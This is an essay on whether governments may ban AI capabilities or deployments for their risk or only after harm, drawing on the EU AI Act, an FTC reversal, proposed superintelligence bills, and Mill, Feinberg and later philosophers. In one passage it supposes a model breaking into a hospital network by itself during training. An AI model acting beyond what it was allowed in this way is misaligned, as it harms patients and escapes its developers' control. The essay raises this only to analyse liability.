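# Risk and harm as grounds for prohibiting AI capabilities and deployments

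## What it means to ban an AI system for its risk or for its harm

A government can prohibit an artificial intelligence (AI) system because the system has hurt people, or because it might. Lawmakers have long faced the same choice in criminal law and product safety law, with dangerous things from loaded guns to pesticides, and have not settled on a single answer in either field. They are now making the choice for AI, and many of the outcomes they fear most have not happened.

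Policymakers have recently taken opposing positions on whether possible harm is enough to ban an AI system. In December 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, lifted its ban on a company's AI service for writing customer reviews. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC declined to treat such a tool as illegal "merely because of the possibility that someone might use it for fraud". Nine months later, legislators in Washington and London proposed prison for people who build superintelligence (roughly, AI that outdoes humans or could overpower their institutions), whether or not the system has hurt anyone. The US bill provides for up to 20 years in some cases, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the campaign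 group ControlAI's published draft of the UK measure, sets a maximum of life in prison. Neither bill is likely to pass, but both raise the question of whether the state needs evidence that an AI system has harmed someone, or good evidence that it will, before banning it.

### Harm, hazard, exposure and risk

An AI model that is good at finding security flaws in software can read a program's code, notice a mistake that would let an outsider in, and write out the steps for getting through. A hospital's security staff want that ability so that they can repair the mistake, but a gang that extorts money from hospitals wants it too.

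Harm is a setback to someone's interests. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg added that, for legal purposes, the setback must also wrong the person. When a gang locks a hospital out of its records and surgeons cancel operations, the patients suffer harm in both senses. A security consultant who loses contracts because an AI model does the work more cheaply also suffers a setback, but nobody has wronged her, so on Feinberg's account the law should not protect her from it.

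Official lists of harms are broader. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD (an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries), includes injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, and damage to property, communities or the environment. It also includes violations of human rights and breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights. Training a model on proprietary material can infringe copyright, and Perset and Aranda give this as an example of harm before broad deployment. By their list, the flaw-finding model could have caused harm before it found any flaws. A rule that permits bans "only for harm" could therefore allow many bans or few, depending on which harms it counts.

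A hazard is a property or event that could lead to harm, whether or not anyone is exposed to it. Here the hazard is the model's ability to find a way in. It exists once training ends, even if the developer keeps the model on a machine with no network connection.

Exposure is what puts people within reach of the hazard. The term comes from disaster planning. *Exposure* (2017), from the United Nations' disaster agency, UNDRR, defines it as the situation of people, housing, infrastructure and other assets in hazard-prone areas. The idea also applies to software. A hospital is exposed if it runs the flawed program and someone with the model can reach its network. Planners also consider vulnerability, which PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* explains as whatever makes people or assets more susceptible to a hazard's impact. A hospital with no offline copy of its records is more vulnerable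 than one that can restore them the same day.

Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Article 3(2) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines it almost identically, as the "combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of ..." (European Commission, *Article 3*). Article 3 defines 68 terms, but harm is not one of them.

Some invented numbers show how the terms fit together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals run the flawed program, each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a break-in this year, and a break-in costs £10 million. One common way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them:

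expected loss = hospitals exposed × probability of a break-in × cost of a break-in

That gives 1,000 × 0.001 × £10 million, or £10 million a year. Now suppose the software's maker sends out a repair before the model's release and 900 hospitals install it. The expected loss falls to £1 million. The model has not changed at all; the hazard is what it was, and nine-tenths of the risk has gone because exposure fell. Perset and Aranda make a similar point with a chemical plant, where the risk of an explosion is greater if many people live nearby. (Strictly, the neighbours do not make an explosion likelier. They make it worse.)

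Article 3(2) does not prescribe multiplication, which has limits. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a £10 billion shutdown of the whole health system also has an expected loss of £10 million, and the definition does not specify whether regulators should treat the two cases alike. The AI Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, which have no price. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* describes this as a puzzle in the Act, because the word "risk" implies quantities while protecting rights calls for a qualitative judgment.

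The difference between hazard and risk matters for how a legislature words a ban. A statute that forbids any model able to break into computer networks responds to a hazard, because it applies whether 1,000 hospitals are exposed or none. Its supporters may be right that the ability is a good proxy for the risk, but they need to argue for that.

### Three meanings of "only on the basis of harm"

People who object to early bans often say that the law should restrict technology only on the basis of harm. This claim could be about when the state may act, which reasons it may act on, or how much evidence it needs.

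On the *after-harm reading*, a ban has a harm trigger, meaning that it applies only after someone has been harmed. The regulator leaves the flaw-finding model alone until somebody has used it to break into a hospital. The best case for waiting is that a real attack supplies evidence that forecasts lack. It shows who used the model, how they used it, and perhaps whether they could have managed without it. The obvious drawback is that the first victims are harmed before the regulator acts, and the harm may be severe.

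This reading is still unclear about near misses. One would occur if the gang had the model's instructions but the hospital installed the repair an hour before the attack. Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards and reserve "incident" for actual harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses "incident" for both near misses and harmful events, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. So a statute that lets a regulator act "after an incident" might have a harm trigger or a risk trigger (one that applies when harm is likely enough or grave enough, though none has occurred), depending on which definition the drafters used.

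The *harm-to-others reading* concerns the state's reasons. It is the harm principle, usually traced to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859): the state may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others. The principle rules out coercing people for their own good or because their conduct is immoral. Suppose a law forbids the sale of the flaw-finding model to anonymous customers in order to protect patients. Its purpose is one the principle allows. The principle rules out forbidding the model because careless users might wipe their own hard drives, even if hundreds have already done so.

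The harm principle allows the state to ban something because of its risk, since preventing a harm means acting before it happens, when there is only a risk of it. But the principle in its bare form sets no threshold, so it does not show that any particular risk is enough for a ban.

Under the *likely-harm reading*, a ban requires proof that harm is likely, not merely possible. US consumer law has a similar test. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", provided that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury and that benefits do not outweigh it. The words "likely to cause" let the FTC act before anyone loses money. When the agency dropped its case against the review-writing service, it objected on this point that the complaint had shown neither injury nor a likelihood of injury.

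A test based only on whether harm is likely would ignore the 1-in-1,000 chance of a £10 billion shutdown described above, as it would any unlikely harm, however large the loss. Article 3(2) defines risk by the severity of harm as well as its probability, so the test would leave out half of the definition.

The readings part ways on quite simple facts:

| What has happened with the flaw-finding model | After-harm: may the state ban it? | Harm-to-others: may the state ban it? | Likely-harm: may the state ban it? |
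|---|---|---|---|
| A gang has used it to shut down a hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes, if further attacks are likely |
| No attack yet, but good evidence that one is likely | No | Yes | Yes |
| No attack yet, and nobody can say how likely one is | No | Perhaps; the principle sets no threshold | No |
| It has wiped the files of users who knew the danger, and nobody else's | Yes | No | Yes, if further losses are likely |

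Much of the argument about AI bans comes from starting with one of these readings and ending with another. A critic may cite Mill for the claim that the state must wait until somebody gets hurt, although Mill's principle is about preventing harm. The same shift can occur in a summary. JD Supra's *The FTC Walks Back Its Rytr Enforcement Action* explains the FTC's reversal by saying that potential misuse is not enough "without evidence of fraud or tangible consumer harm". That wording seems to require injuries that have already occurred, which the statute does not.

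The harm principle lets the state act on risk, as supporters of bans point out, but they treat this as settling the matter. They still have to show that the particular risk is large enough and that a ban is the right response to it.

The labels that policy writers use do little to distinguish bans based on risk from bans based on harm. *The terminology of AI regulation*, by Coleman, Baldridge and Sandhu, contrasts the "risk" metric of the EU's AI Act with the "harms-based" approach of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that never became law. But the paper describes regulating AI harms as finding where a system's use could do serious damage and taking proportionate measures to prevent it, which means that risk triggers the harms-based approach too.

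### Where the law can act, and by what means

The law can intervene when someone develops, possesses, releases or uses the flaw-finding model. A capability ban prohibits making or holding a system because of what it can do, while a deployment ban prohibits releasing the system or using it for a given purpose.

Much of the AI Act applies from release onwards. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The key events are "placing on the market", which means first making a system or model available in the EU, and "putting into service", which means supplying a system for first use, including the provider's own use. A company that built the flaw-finding system and ran it for itself, without selling it, could still be putting it into service. The Act also covers users, whom it calls "deployers",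 except people who use a system in a personal, non-professional activity. ControlAI's draft bill applies earlier, making developing, deploying and operating separate offences.

Early intervention requires more guesswork. A regulator who wants to stop the flaw-finding model in training has to predict what it will be able to do, who will get hold of it and what they will do with it, while a police officer who catches the gang scanning a hospital's network has to predict very little. The early ban also stops the hospital's own security staff from using the model to fix flaws, whereas a ban on unauthorised break-ins doesn't affect their work.

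However, a late intervention may not work. The AI Act defines "recall" as getting a system back from its deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. That is feasible for a model that runs only on the developer's servers. But if the developer has published the model's files for anyone to download, no authority can collect the copies, and a ban imposed only after a first attack may come too late to prevent a second.

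Regulators can act early on a risk without banning the activity. Li notes in *Risk regulation and tort damage in the era of AI* that a risky activity need not be prohibited, because its expected benefits may exceed its expected costs, and concludes that the extent of regulation should follow the level of risk. The AI Act takes this approach. In *Risk levels*, the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, explains that the Act regulates higher risks more strictly and places few or no duties on spam filters and most other everyday systems. The Act bans only a short list of practices outright.

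Short of a ban, a legislature can require a licence, so that nobody may release a model until an authority approves it. The US superintelligence bill would require one for advanced systems that fall below its outright prohibition. A duty of care is milder because it lets anyone build or use the model but requires them to take reasonable precautions. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports the view of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which examined liability for AI under English private law, that doctors, lawyers and other professionals might be liable for AI harms if they fail to use reasonable skill and care. In other situations, such as product liability, a business might be liable without being at fault.

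Compensation leaves people free to act and makes them pay for the damage, through court awards, contracts, insurance or funds that pay out regardless of fault. The harm trigger fits naturally with compensation, but some harms go uncompensated because courts do not recognise every harm as damage. Li cites German equal treatment law, under which a job applicant who suffers discrimination cannot recover for the lost opportunity as such and may claim only three months' wages. A patient whose hospital postponed her operation for a week might find it just as hard to claim for her loss.

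The choice between a ban and a licensing requirement also determines who has the burden of proof. A ban that follows the likely-harm reading requires the regulator to show that the flaw-finding model is dangerous, whereas a licensing requirement can make the developer show that it is safe enough. If nobody can say how likely an attack is, the ban fails and the model goes on sale, but the licensing requirement keeps it off the market.

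## What the harm principle says about risk

Mill's harm principle doesn't specify how much risk justifies interference. He dealt with that question in the last two chapters of *On Liberty*, through cases about drunk policemen, poison and an unsafe bridge. He offers no numerical threshold, but the cases show which risks he thought the law could act on, and that he usually wanted it to act gently.

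### Mill's "definite risk of damage"

Chapter IV of *On Liberty* is mainly about people who damage themselves. Mill accepted that such conduct affects others, since a man who drinks or wastes his money can also hurt his family and set a bad example, but he denied that this alone justifies legal interference. He thought the law should not punish anyone simply for being drunk, but should punish a soldier or policeman who is drunk on duty. He placed conduct outside the province of liberty whenever it involves "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" to an individual or to the public.

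The drunk policeman may not have hurt anybody, so critics who cite Mill for the after-harm reading have his own example against them.

It is tempting to read "definite" as "highly probable", but Mill's contrast is with injury that is "merely contingent" or "constructive". By this he meant conduct that breaches no specific duty to the public and causes no perceptible hurt to any assignable person except the one who does it. A policeman who drinks through one quiet night shift will probably do no damage at all. What seems to make the risk definite is that we can say what the danger is and which duty he has failed in. If that is right, the flaw-finding model poses a definite risk to the hospitals that run the flawed program, even at odds of 1 in 1,000. The complaint that AI makes people lazy looks more like the contingent kind, which Mill thought society could put up with for the sake of freedom.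 (The phrase can't bear too much weight. Mill was deciding when a private vice becomes a public matter, not writing a test for dangerous products.)

Chapter V of *On Liberty* puts the principle more generally. Mill wrote there that only "damage, or probability of damage" to other people's interests can justify interference, but that it does not always do so. A candidate who wins a competitive examination causes a loss to everyone she beats. Society does not interfere unless she used fraud, treachery or force, because people are better off overall when they can compete. The security consultant who loses contracts to the flaw-finding model is in the same position as the beaten candidates.

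### Poison, the bridge and the abuse of prevention

Poison is Mill's closest parallel to a dangerous AI model, since sellers supply it to strangers and most buyers have a legitimate use for it. He wrote that if people bought poison only to commit murder, the state could rightly prohibit its manufacture as well as its sale. He would therefore have accepted something like a capability ban on a product with no innocent use. But poisons do have innocent uses, and a restriction aimed at murderers also restricts legitimate buyers.

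Mill also held that selling goods to the public is a social act, so society may regulate it, and that the person with a complaint about liberty is the buyer. On this view, the hospital's security staff, as buyers, would have the complaint that matters if the flaw-finding model were restricted, and the developer's wish to sell it would count for little.

Mill's solution was to make crime easier to trace. The state could require a warning label on poison, because no buyer could want to be unaware of the danger. It could also make the seller keep a register of the time of sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. Mill borrowed Jeremy Bentham's term "preappointed evidence" for such records. He rejected a rule that every buyer must have a doctor's certificate, because it would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. Under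 an equivalent rule for AI, a developer would record who each customer is and what they want the model for, but would not need an official's approval for each sale.

Mill's register of poison sales applies only partly to AI. A register deters people who fear detection, and a gang that works from abroad through a front company has less to fear than a poisoner in a small town. If the developer publishes the model's files, there is no seller to keep the register. The size of the harm also matters. Mill accepted some risk of poisoning so that honest buyers could get what they needed, but he did not consider a product that would let one buyer close every hospital in the country.

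Mill's bridge case is easier to misuse. Mill argued that if a man starts across a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, the official may seize him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the harm is possible but not certain, the official should warn him and let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious or otherwise unable to think. The man is risking only his own life, so the case doesn't show that the state needs certainty before it may use force to protect others, though it can sound that way out of context. Mill would clearly warn the careless users who might wipe their own hard drives, but the case doesn't fit patients, who never decided to run the risk.

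A middle course between waiting for harm and acting on risk alone is to restrict those who have already caused harm. Mill thought the law could single out a person convicted of violence while drunk and penalise him merely for getting drunk again. The earlier harm is evidence of the later risk. On the same reasoning, if a developer had let a dangerous model be stolen, a regulator might forbid that developer to train another without restricting its competitors.

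Mill thought the government's power to prevent crimes was "far more liable to be abused" than its power to punish them, because almost any legitimate freedom can "fairly" be described as making some offence easier. The gang that attacks hospitals also uses email to demand the ransom and translation software to write the demand. Each tool adds a little to the risk. If any increase in risk were enough for a ban, a regulator could honestly justify banning all of them.

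Even so, Mill thought that the state, or anyone else, may step in before any harm occurs if they see a person "evidently preparing to commit a crime". His warning is a good reason to require more than some increase in risk, but it does not support a harm trigger.

### Feinberg's definition and his rules for risk

Feinberg (1984), in *Harm to Others*, makes the fullest modern attempt to say how much more. He defines harm as a setback that also wrongs the person. Consent therefore matters, because he holds that nobody is wrongfully harmed by conduct to which he has fully consented. *Harm and the Volenti Principle* (2011) examines this claim in detail.

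Feinberg's version of the principle is looser than Mill's, which holds that preventing harm to others is the only purpose that justifies coercion. Feinberg held that preventing such harm is always a good reason for a criminal law, provided that no other means would work as well without doing more damage to other values. He allowed that there may be other good reasons, such as preventing serious offence.

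He then added "mediating maxims" to guide legislators in applying the principle to hard cases. Under these maxims, trivial harms never justify a prohibition. The graver a possible harm is, the less probable it needs to be to justify one. Legislators must also weigh the value of the dangerous conduct to the person engaged in it and to everyone else. An ambulance driver and a joyrider may create much the same danger at the same speed, but it is reasonable to accept the danger from the ambulance.

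In the hospital example, 1,000 hospitals each face a 1-in-1,000 chance of a break-in this year. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is about 63%, so the likely-harm reading would cover the break-ins. Under Feinberg's rules, the 1-in-1,000 chance of a £10 billion shutdown also counts, because the gravity of the harm makes up for its low probability.

Suppose also that security staff who use the model prevent £15 million of losses a year (this figure is invented too), and that a rule limiting sales to identified hospitals and security firms would keep most of that benefit while shutting out most attackers.

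| Rule | Expected loss from break-ins | Losses that defenders prevent | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may buy the model | £10 million | £15 million | £5 million gain |
| Only identified hospitals and security firms may buy it | £2 million | £14 million | £12 million gain |
| Nobody may build or sell it | None | None | Nil |

On these figures the ban is the worst of the three options. But if there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance of a shutdown costing £100 billion, and limiting sales removes four-fifths of that risk as well, the shutdown adds £100 million to the expected loss under open sale and £20 million under limited sale. Limited sale then shows an £8 million loss, and the ban comes out ahead because of one number that nobody could measure with any confidence.

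Feinberg's rules do not fix this, and he did not offer them as a formula. A legislator can use them to see whether each consideration counts for or against a ban, but not how much weight to give it. Two legislators could therefore accept every rule and still vote differently on the flaw-finding model. But they could not oppose a ban merely because an attack is unlikely, or support one merely because an attack would be terrible.

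### Two harm principles

Duff and Marshall (2015), in *'Abstract Endangerment', Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, argue that Mill, Feinberg and many later writers shift between two versions of the harm principle. Under the *Harmful Conduct Principle*, we have good reason to make conduct a crime if it wrongfully causes harm to others or creates a danger of doing so. Under the *Harm Prevention Principle*, we have good reason to make conduct a crime if criminalising it will efficiently prevent harm to others, even if the conduct itself is harmless.

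Drink-driving laws show how the Harmful Conduct Principle and the Harm Prevention Principle differ. A legislature could forbid driving while unfit through drink, or driving with more than a set amount of alcohol in the blood. Some people over the limit drive safely and know it, perhaps because they have been tested. They endanger nobody, so the Harmful Conduct Principle gives no reason to punish them. The Harm Prevention Principle does support the fixed limit, because it deters better and is easier to enforce. An exception for drivers who think they are safe would also be useless, because drivers tend to overestimate their competence.

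The two principles differ in the same way over building a dangerous model. Suppose a developer trains the flaw-finding model on a guarded machine with no network connection and intends to supply it only to hospitals. No one would suffer unless a thief stole the model and a gang used it. Duff and Marshall count a danger as direct only if the harm would follow without further human actions or unforeseeable events, so the developer has not created a direct danger. They also discuss whether people are responsible for making other people's crimes easier, for example by leaving a gun in a parked car, but they think the scope of such a duty is too uncertain to be a good basis for criminal law. The Harmful Conduct Principle therefore gives little support to punishing this developer for building the model.

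The Harm Prevention Principle can support a ban or a licence requirement for AI models that are unsafe to build without secure machines. Either might prevent more harm than a rule against building such models carelessly, because a regulator can't easily tell which developers have secure machines, and careless developers may sincerely believe that theirs are secure.

The case is different if the model can act without instructions. Suppose it breaks into a hospital's network by itself during a training exercise, and the developer could have foreseen this. The harm occurs without any act by a thief or gang, so building the model carelessly looks like dangerous conduct in Duff and Marshall's sense. Both principles may therefore support a capability ban on systems that might act by themselves, while a ban on building dangerous tools depends mostly on the Harm Prevention Principle.

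That position is weaker than it sounds, because the Harm Prevention Principle makes it very easy to create crimes. A criminal conviction condemns the offender, and a careful developer who endangered nobody does not seem to deserve condemnation. Duff and Marshall answer that a legislature first makes a regulation because it will prevent harm efficiently and without unreasonable burdens. People then have a civic duty to obey it, and breaking it is a wrong even when the breach is safe. On their account, the court convicts the careful developer for breaking a fair rule, not for endangering patients.

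Duff and Marshall argue that if a driver is convicted only of exceeding the alcohol limit, the sentence should not assume that he was unfit to drive unless the prosecution has proved it. German law makes a similar distinction, with a maximum sentence of one year for driving while unfit through drink and five years if doing so endangers someone. On this approach, the life sentence in ControlAI's draft bill would be hard to justify by the breach alone. The prosecution would need to show that the particular project was dangerous, or supporters would need some other argument for such a heavy penalty.

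A careful developer may also complain that she is being restricted because other people are careless. Duff and Marshall accept that this is true of careful drivers, but reply that the burden is fair if it is not too heavy. They also consider letting expert drivers earn exemptions by passing a test, though they worry that rich people could buy their way out of the ordinary rules. Similarly, large AI companies could presumably afford a licence more easily than small ones. But a capability ban may be a much heavier burden than an alcohol limit, because it may require a developer to give up her entire line of research rather than a drink. The drink-driving comparison therefore supports tests and licences more strongly than it supports a complete ban, unless the danger is much greater than anything a driver can cause.

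*Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition* (Tadros, 2011) considers whether the state may criminalise only harmful conduct, and whether it may criminalise conduct only when doing so prevents harm. Tadros concludes that neither principle is valid as it stands, though each contains part of the truth.

### Harcourt's collapse argument

A more radical criticism is that these refinements don't matter because the harm principle no longer excludes anything. Harcourt's *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* (1999) traces how this happened in American debates about morality. In the 1960s, liberals used the principle to oppose laws on homosexuality and pornography. Their opponents wanted to enforce morality for its own sake, and liberals could reply that immorality without harm doesn't justify a law.

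By the 1990s, supporters of restriction had begun to base their arguments on harm. When fourteen Chicago neighbourhoods voted in 1998 to shut their liquor stores and bars, Mayor Richard Daley spoke of home values and children, not the sinfulness of drinking. In New York, Mayor Rudolph Giuliani defended strict enforcement against graffiti by arguing that minor disorder leads to serious crime. Opponents of restriction changed their arguments too. Drug reformers, who had once called marijuana use a victimless crime, now emphasised the harms of the war on drugs.

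Harcourt argues that the harm principle cannot settle a dispute once both sides can point to a non-trivial harm, because it sets only a threshold and contains no method for comparing harms. Feinberg had conceded much of this. In a passage Harcourt quotes, Feinberg left the comparison to the legislator's "own fallible judgment rather than spurious formulas". Harcourt was fairly optimistic about the principle's collapse, which he thought might lead to better-informed decisions by drawing attention to the harm in most human activities. Smith (2004), in *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle*, is more critical. He thinks the principle gives advocates an unearned rhetorical advantage, and he would abandon it.

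The debate about the flaw-finding model fits Harcourt's description well. Supporters of a ban point to patients whose surgeons cancel operations after an attack. Opponents point to patients in hospitals whose staff could have found the flaw with the model if the law had let them use it. Both harms are real, and citing Mill doesn't help us choose between them.

Harcourt, however, was writing about conduct that many people already thought immoral, where talk of harm replaced talk of sin. An attack on a hospital is plainly harmful, so the argument for banning AI to prevent such attacks satisfies the principle without stretching the concept of harm. Harcourt's point that the principle is easy to satisfy still applies.

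### Wrongfulness, necessity and proportionality

Defenders of the principle can reply that it never worked alone. The wrongfulness requirement excludes some claims, such as the consultant's lost contracts, before any weighing begins. Mere disapproval fails even earlier, since The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* explains that, for Mill, people who simply think my conduct foolish or wrong are not even slightly harmed by it. McLeod similarly distinguishes harming people from merely affecting them badly, based on the difference between needs and attitudes. On this view, hating the idea of machines writing poetry is an attitude and therefore no reason for a ban.

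Holtug (2002) doubts that any such line can be defended. If every negative effect counts as harm, the principle does not protect liberty, and he argues that narrower definitions also fail, including those that define harm in moral terms. For example, if a company trains a model on a novelist's books without permission, whether it wrongs her depends on what rights authors ought to have. People who disagree about those rights will also disagree about whether there is any harm to prevent. Requiring harm to be wrongful usefully excludes disgust and ordinary competition, but it does not help with the flaw-finding model, because an attack on a hospital obviously wrongs the patients.

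The necessity requirement gives more guidance. Feinberg included it in the harm principle itself, through his proviso about other means, so Harcourt slightly overstates his case when he says that the principle offers no guidance once both sides have shown harm. If limiting sales to identified buyers would protect patients as well as a ban would, and let hospitals keep their tool, the case for the ban fails without any need to compare the two kinds of harm. The proviso is weak, however, because it requires the alternative to be "equally effective". An enforceable ban will usually prevent at least slightly more harm than a milder rule, so a supporter of the ban can say that the milder rule fails this test.

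At that stage the legislator has to ask whether the extra protection justifies the burdens it imposes. This question of proportionality is why nobody proposes to ban email to stop ransom demands. Harcourt said the harm principle could not make this comparison. Edwards (2014), in *Harm Principles*, has a good answer to the charge that this makes the principle useless, which is that no plausible version of it treats preventing harm as enough to make coercion permissible. A law that prevented harm could still be impermissible because it violated basic rights. Harcourt recognises that other considerations, such as constitutional limits, may count against a law. His argument succeeds against people who expect the harm principle to decide the matter, but it doesn't show that a government may ban whatever is risky.

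A supporter of banning the flaw-finding model therefore has to argue that the alternatives are inadequate. The strongest ground would be evidence that a mistake under the milder rule could not be undone. If one approved buyer leaks the files, any gang can get a copy, and the sales register will help the police find the leaker but won't protect hospitals from attack.

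## Whether being exposed to a risk is itself a harm

A supporter of a ban might be able to skip some of this argument if putting people at risk already harms them. A dangerous AI system would then have done harm as soon as it endangered anyone, and the state could ban it before the first attack, even on the after-harm reading.

Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, tests whether being exposed to a risk is itself a harm with a case he calls Roulette. Shooter plays Russian roulette with her sleeping housemate, Target, by pointing the gun at her and pulling the trigger. No bullet comes out, and Shooter never plays again. If Target heard about it the next morning, she might be frightened, buy a lock or move out, and Bowen accepts that those would be harms. But suppose Target never hears about it, and wakes up with the same health, plans and opinion of her housemate. Shooter has plainly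 done something wrong, but it is much less clear that she has harmed Target.

*On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (Maheshwari 2021) distinguishes the claim that a risk has harmful consequences from the claim that being at risk is itself a loss of well-being. A hospital that cancels operations while it checks its network for intruders harms its patients even if there are no intruders, but that harm is a consequence of the risk. The dispute is over what philosophers call pure risks, which have no such consequences because the threatened injury never happens and the victim is unaware of the risk. For example, suppose a developer leaves a model that finds software flaws on an unprotected server for a month, but nobody steals it and no hospital ever finds out. Philosophers disagree about whether the developer harmed the hospitals' patients during that month.

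### Preferring not to be at risk

Claire Finkelstein's *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) argues that exposing someone to a risk is itself a harm, provided the risk is objective. An objective risk depends on facts about the world, such as how often a type of gun fires, and not on what anybody believes. Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* sets out Finkelstein's argument. People prefer not to face a chance of harm, and thwarting someone's preference makes her worse off. People also have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so anyone who imposes such a risk damages that interest and lowers the victim's welfare. The argument has some appeal because we value chances. A lottery ticket is worth something before the draw, and it would be odd if a chance of winning could benefit us but a chance of dying could not harm us.

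Bowen has good replies to two early objections. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry pointed out that people can prefer almost anything, including danger. Bowen replies that preference theories of well-being simply work this way, so a risk doesn't harm someone who doesn't mind it. John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, argued that risk disappears if we count only the preferences of a fully informed person, since she would know whether the gun was going to fire. Bowen replies that she could know everything relevant before the trigger is pulled, including the odds, without knowing the result.

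Bowen's own objection is more serious. We want some things for their own sake and others only as a means. He borrows the example of Dan, who wants snow in the mountains so that he can ski. If it snows but Dan never goes skiing, the snow does him no good. Similarly, Target wants to avoid the risk of being shot because she wants to avoid being shot. She wasn't shot, so frustrating her preference about risk did her no harm.

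A defender of Finkelstein could reply that some people want to be free of risk for its own sake. Bowen finds this odd, because such a person might be indifferent to an injury for which she would be fully compensated, including for any anxiety, yet still want to avoid the risk of it. Even if such people exist, he says, risk would harm only them, and what Shooter does matters just as much when her target is not one of them. Zhou, however, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends the view that people exposed to unwanted risks can suffer harm, while acknowledging that it is widely unpopular.

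Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, makes a similar point about interests. He thinks people have core interests, such as life, health and freedom of movement, and secondary interests that derive from them. Target has a core interest in not being injured, which gives her a secondary interest in people not taking risks with her safety. Perry thinks setting back this secondary interest is not a harm. He relies partly on what he calls a strong intuition, which won't persuade anyone who lacks it. More persuasively, he also argues that those who call risk a harm must do more than show that it sets back some interest. They need a moral argument for treating the secondary interest as equal to the core one.

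Rowe asks when the harm of being at risk is supposed to happen. In his Deadly Bingo case, Beth builds a lottery machine with twenty balls and connects it to a gun that will shoot Adam if ball 13 comes out. Adam knows nothing about it. He can't have suffered the harm when Beth built the machine, because there was no risk until she switched it on. He can't suffer it when a ball comes out either, because by then the risk is over. That leaves the time when the balls are tumbling. Rowe then imagines a perfect predictor who knows that ball 13 will not come out. Someone who had this prediction and was looking after Adam's interests would pay nothing to remove the risk, so Rowe concludes that the risk itself does not affect those interests.

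Nobody has a perfect predictor, though, and a guardian without one would pay a good deal to stop the machine, just as a hospital pays for network security without knowing whether an attack is coming. Rowe replies that this argument makes the harm depend on our ignorance, and that someone's belief cannot set back Adam's interests. He may be right, but it is still rational for the guardian to pay, so risk is a good reason to act whether or not it is a harm.

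### Closed options and damaged dignity

Oberdiek also thinks that risk can be a harm, but he bases this on autonomy instead of preference. On his view, a person is autonomous only if she has enough acceptable options, so taking away safe options sets back her interest in autonomy. If someone lays a trap on a path, people can no longer walk there safely, even if they don't know about the trap and happen to go another way. The argument assumes that autonomy requires a range of actual options and not merely a free choice among the options a person believes she has, that losing autonomy is a harm, and that an unnoticed danger removes an option.

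This account fits some AI risks better than it fits Roulette. As long as a gang can get hold of the flaw-finding model, a hospital with the flawed program can't safely keep its network connected to the internet. The hospital has lost an option, whether or not its managers know it. In Roulette, Target is asleep, and it is hard to say which of her options Shooter has removed. Someone might answer that she could have lost all her future choices, but Bowen replies that Shooter only risked taking them away.

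Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, adds the case of a gunman who shoots at someone in a coma. The victim has no freedom of movement to lose, but the shot is just as wrong. Babies raise the same difficulty. Placani also thinks Oberdiek's account misses what is bad about such acts, since a survivor of attempted murder would hardly complain about losing the option of stepping to the left.

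Placani's own proposal is narrower, covering only cases in which someone deliberately increases a risk to others, without their consent, in order to bring about the harm. She argues that treating someone as a target denies that person's equal moral standing and so sets back their interest in dignity. She counts dignity as a core interest, which lets her answer Perry on his own terms. Perry had set aside cases in which a risk also damages a core interest, and she objects that in doing so he assumed his conclusion.

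In Rowe's reply, Beth aims a gun at Adam and pulls the trigger, believing that one of its six chambers holds a live bullet. The round is actually a blank, so Adam was never in danger, but Beth's contempt for him is the same as it would be with a real bullet. If her act harms his dignity, it does so without any objective risk, so risk can't explain the harm. Bowen adds that Placani has the order backwards, because exposing Target to danger is disrespectful only if we already have a duty not to do it.

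Even if Placani is right, her argument does little to support an AI ban. It covers a gang whose attack on a hospital fails, but a developer who leaves a model unprotected isn't aiming at anyone. Placani distinguishes a person who wants to cause an injury from one who only wants more danger, such as a drag race organiser who puts obstacles on the course to make it more exciting. Shooter, who seems to want the game and not a death, may be more like the organiser. Placani allows that reckless or negligent risks can also damage dignity, but doesn't try to say which ones do.

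### Counting the harm twice

Bowen's last argument applies to every version of the claim that being exposed to a risk is itself a harm. Suppose that someone exposes one person to a 50% risk of an electric shock and another to a 25% risk of the same shock. The shock has a harm of 100, and the harm of each risk is 100 multiplied by its probability. If neither person gets a shock, the first has suffered a harm of 50 and the second 25. If both get one, their total harms are 150 and 125. Bowen thinks this is clearly wrong, because they have suffered the same shock and nothing else. It would also suggest that the first person should receive more compensation.

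Finkelstein anticipated a version of this problem. Her answer was that once the injury happens, it absorbs the harm of the risk, so each person suffers 100 in total. Placani agrees, comparing the risk to a seed that becomes part of the plant. Bowen's numbers show the cost of this answer:

| | Person with a 50% risk | Person with a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if there is no shock | 50 | 25 |
| Total harm after a shock, if the risk counts separately | 150 | 125 |
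| Total harm after a shock, if the shock absorbs the risk | 100 | 100 |
| Extra harm from the shock, if it absorbs the risk | 50 | 75 |

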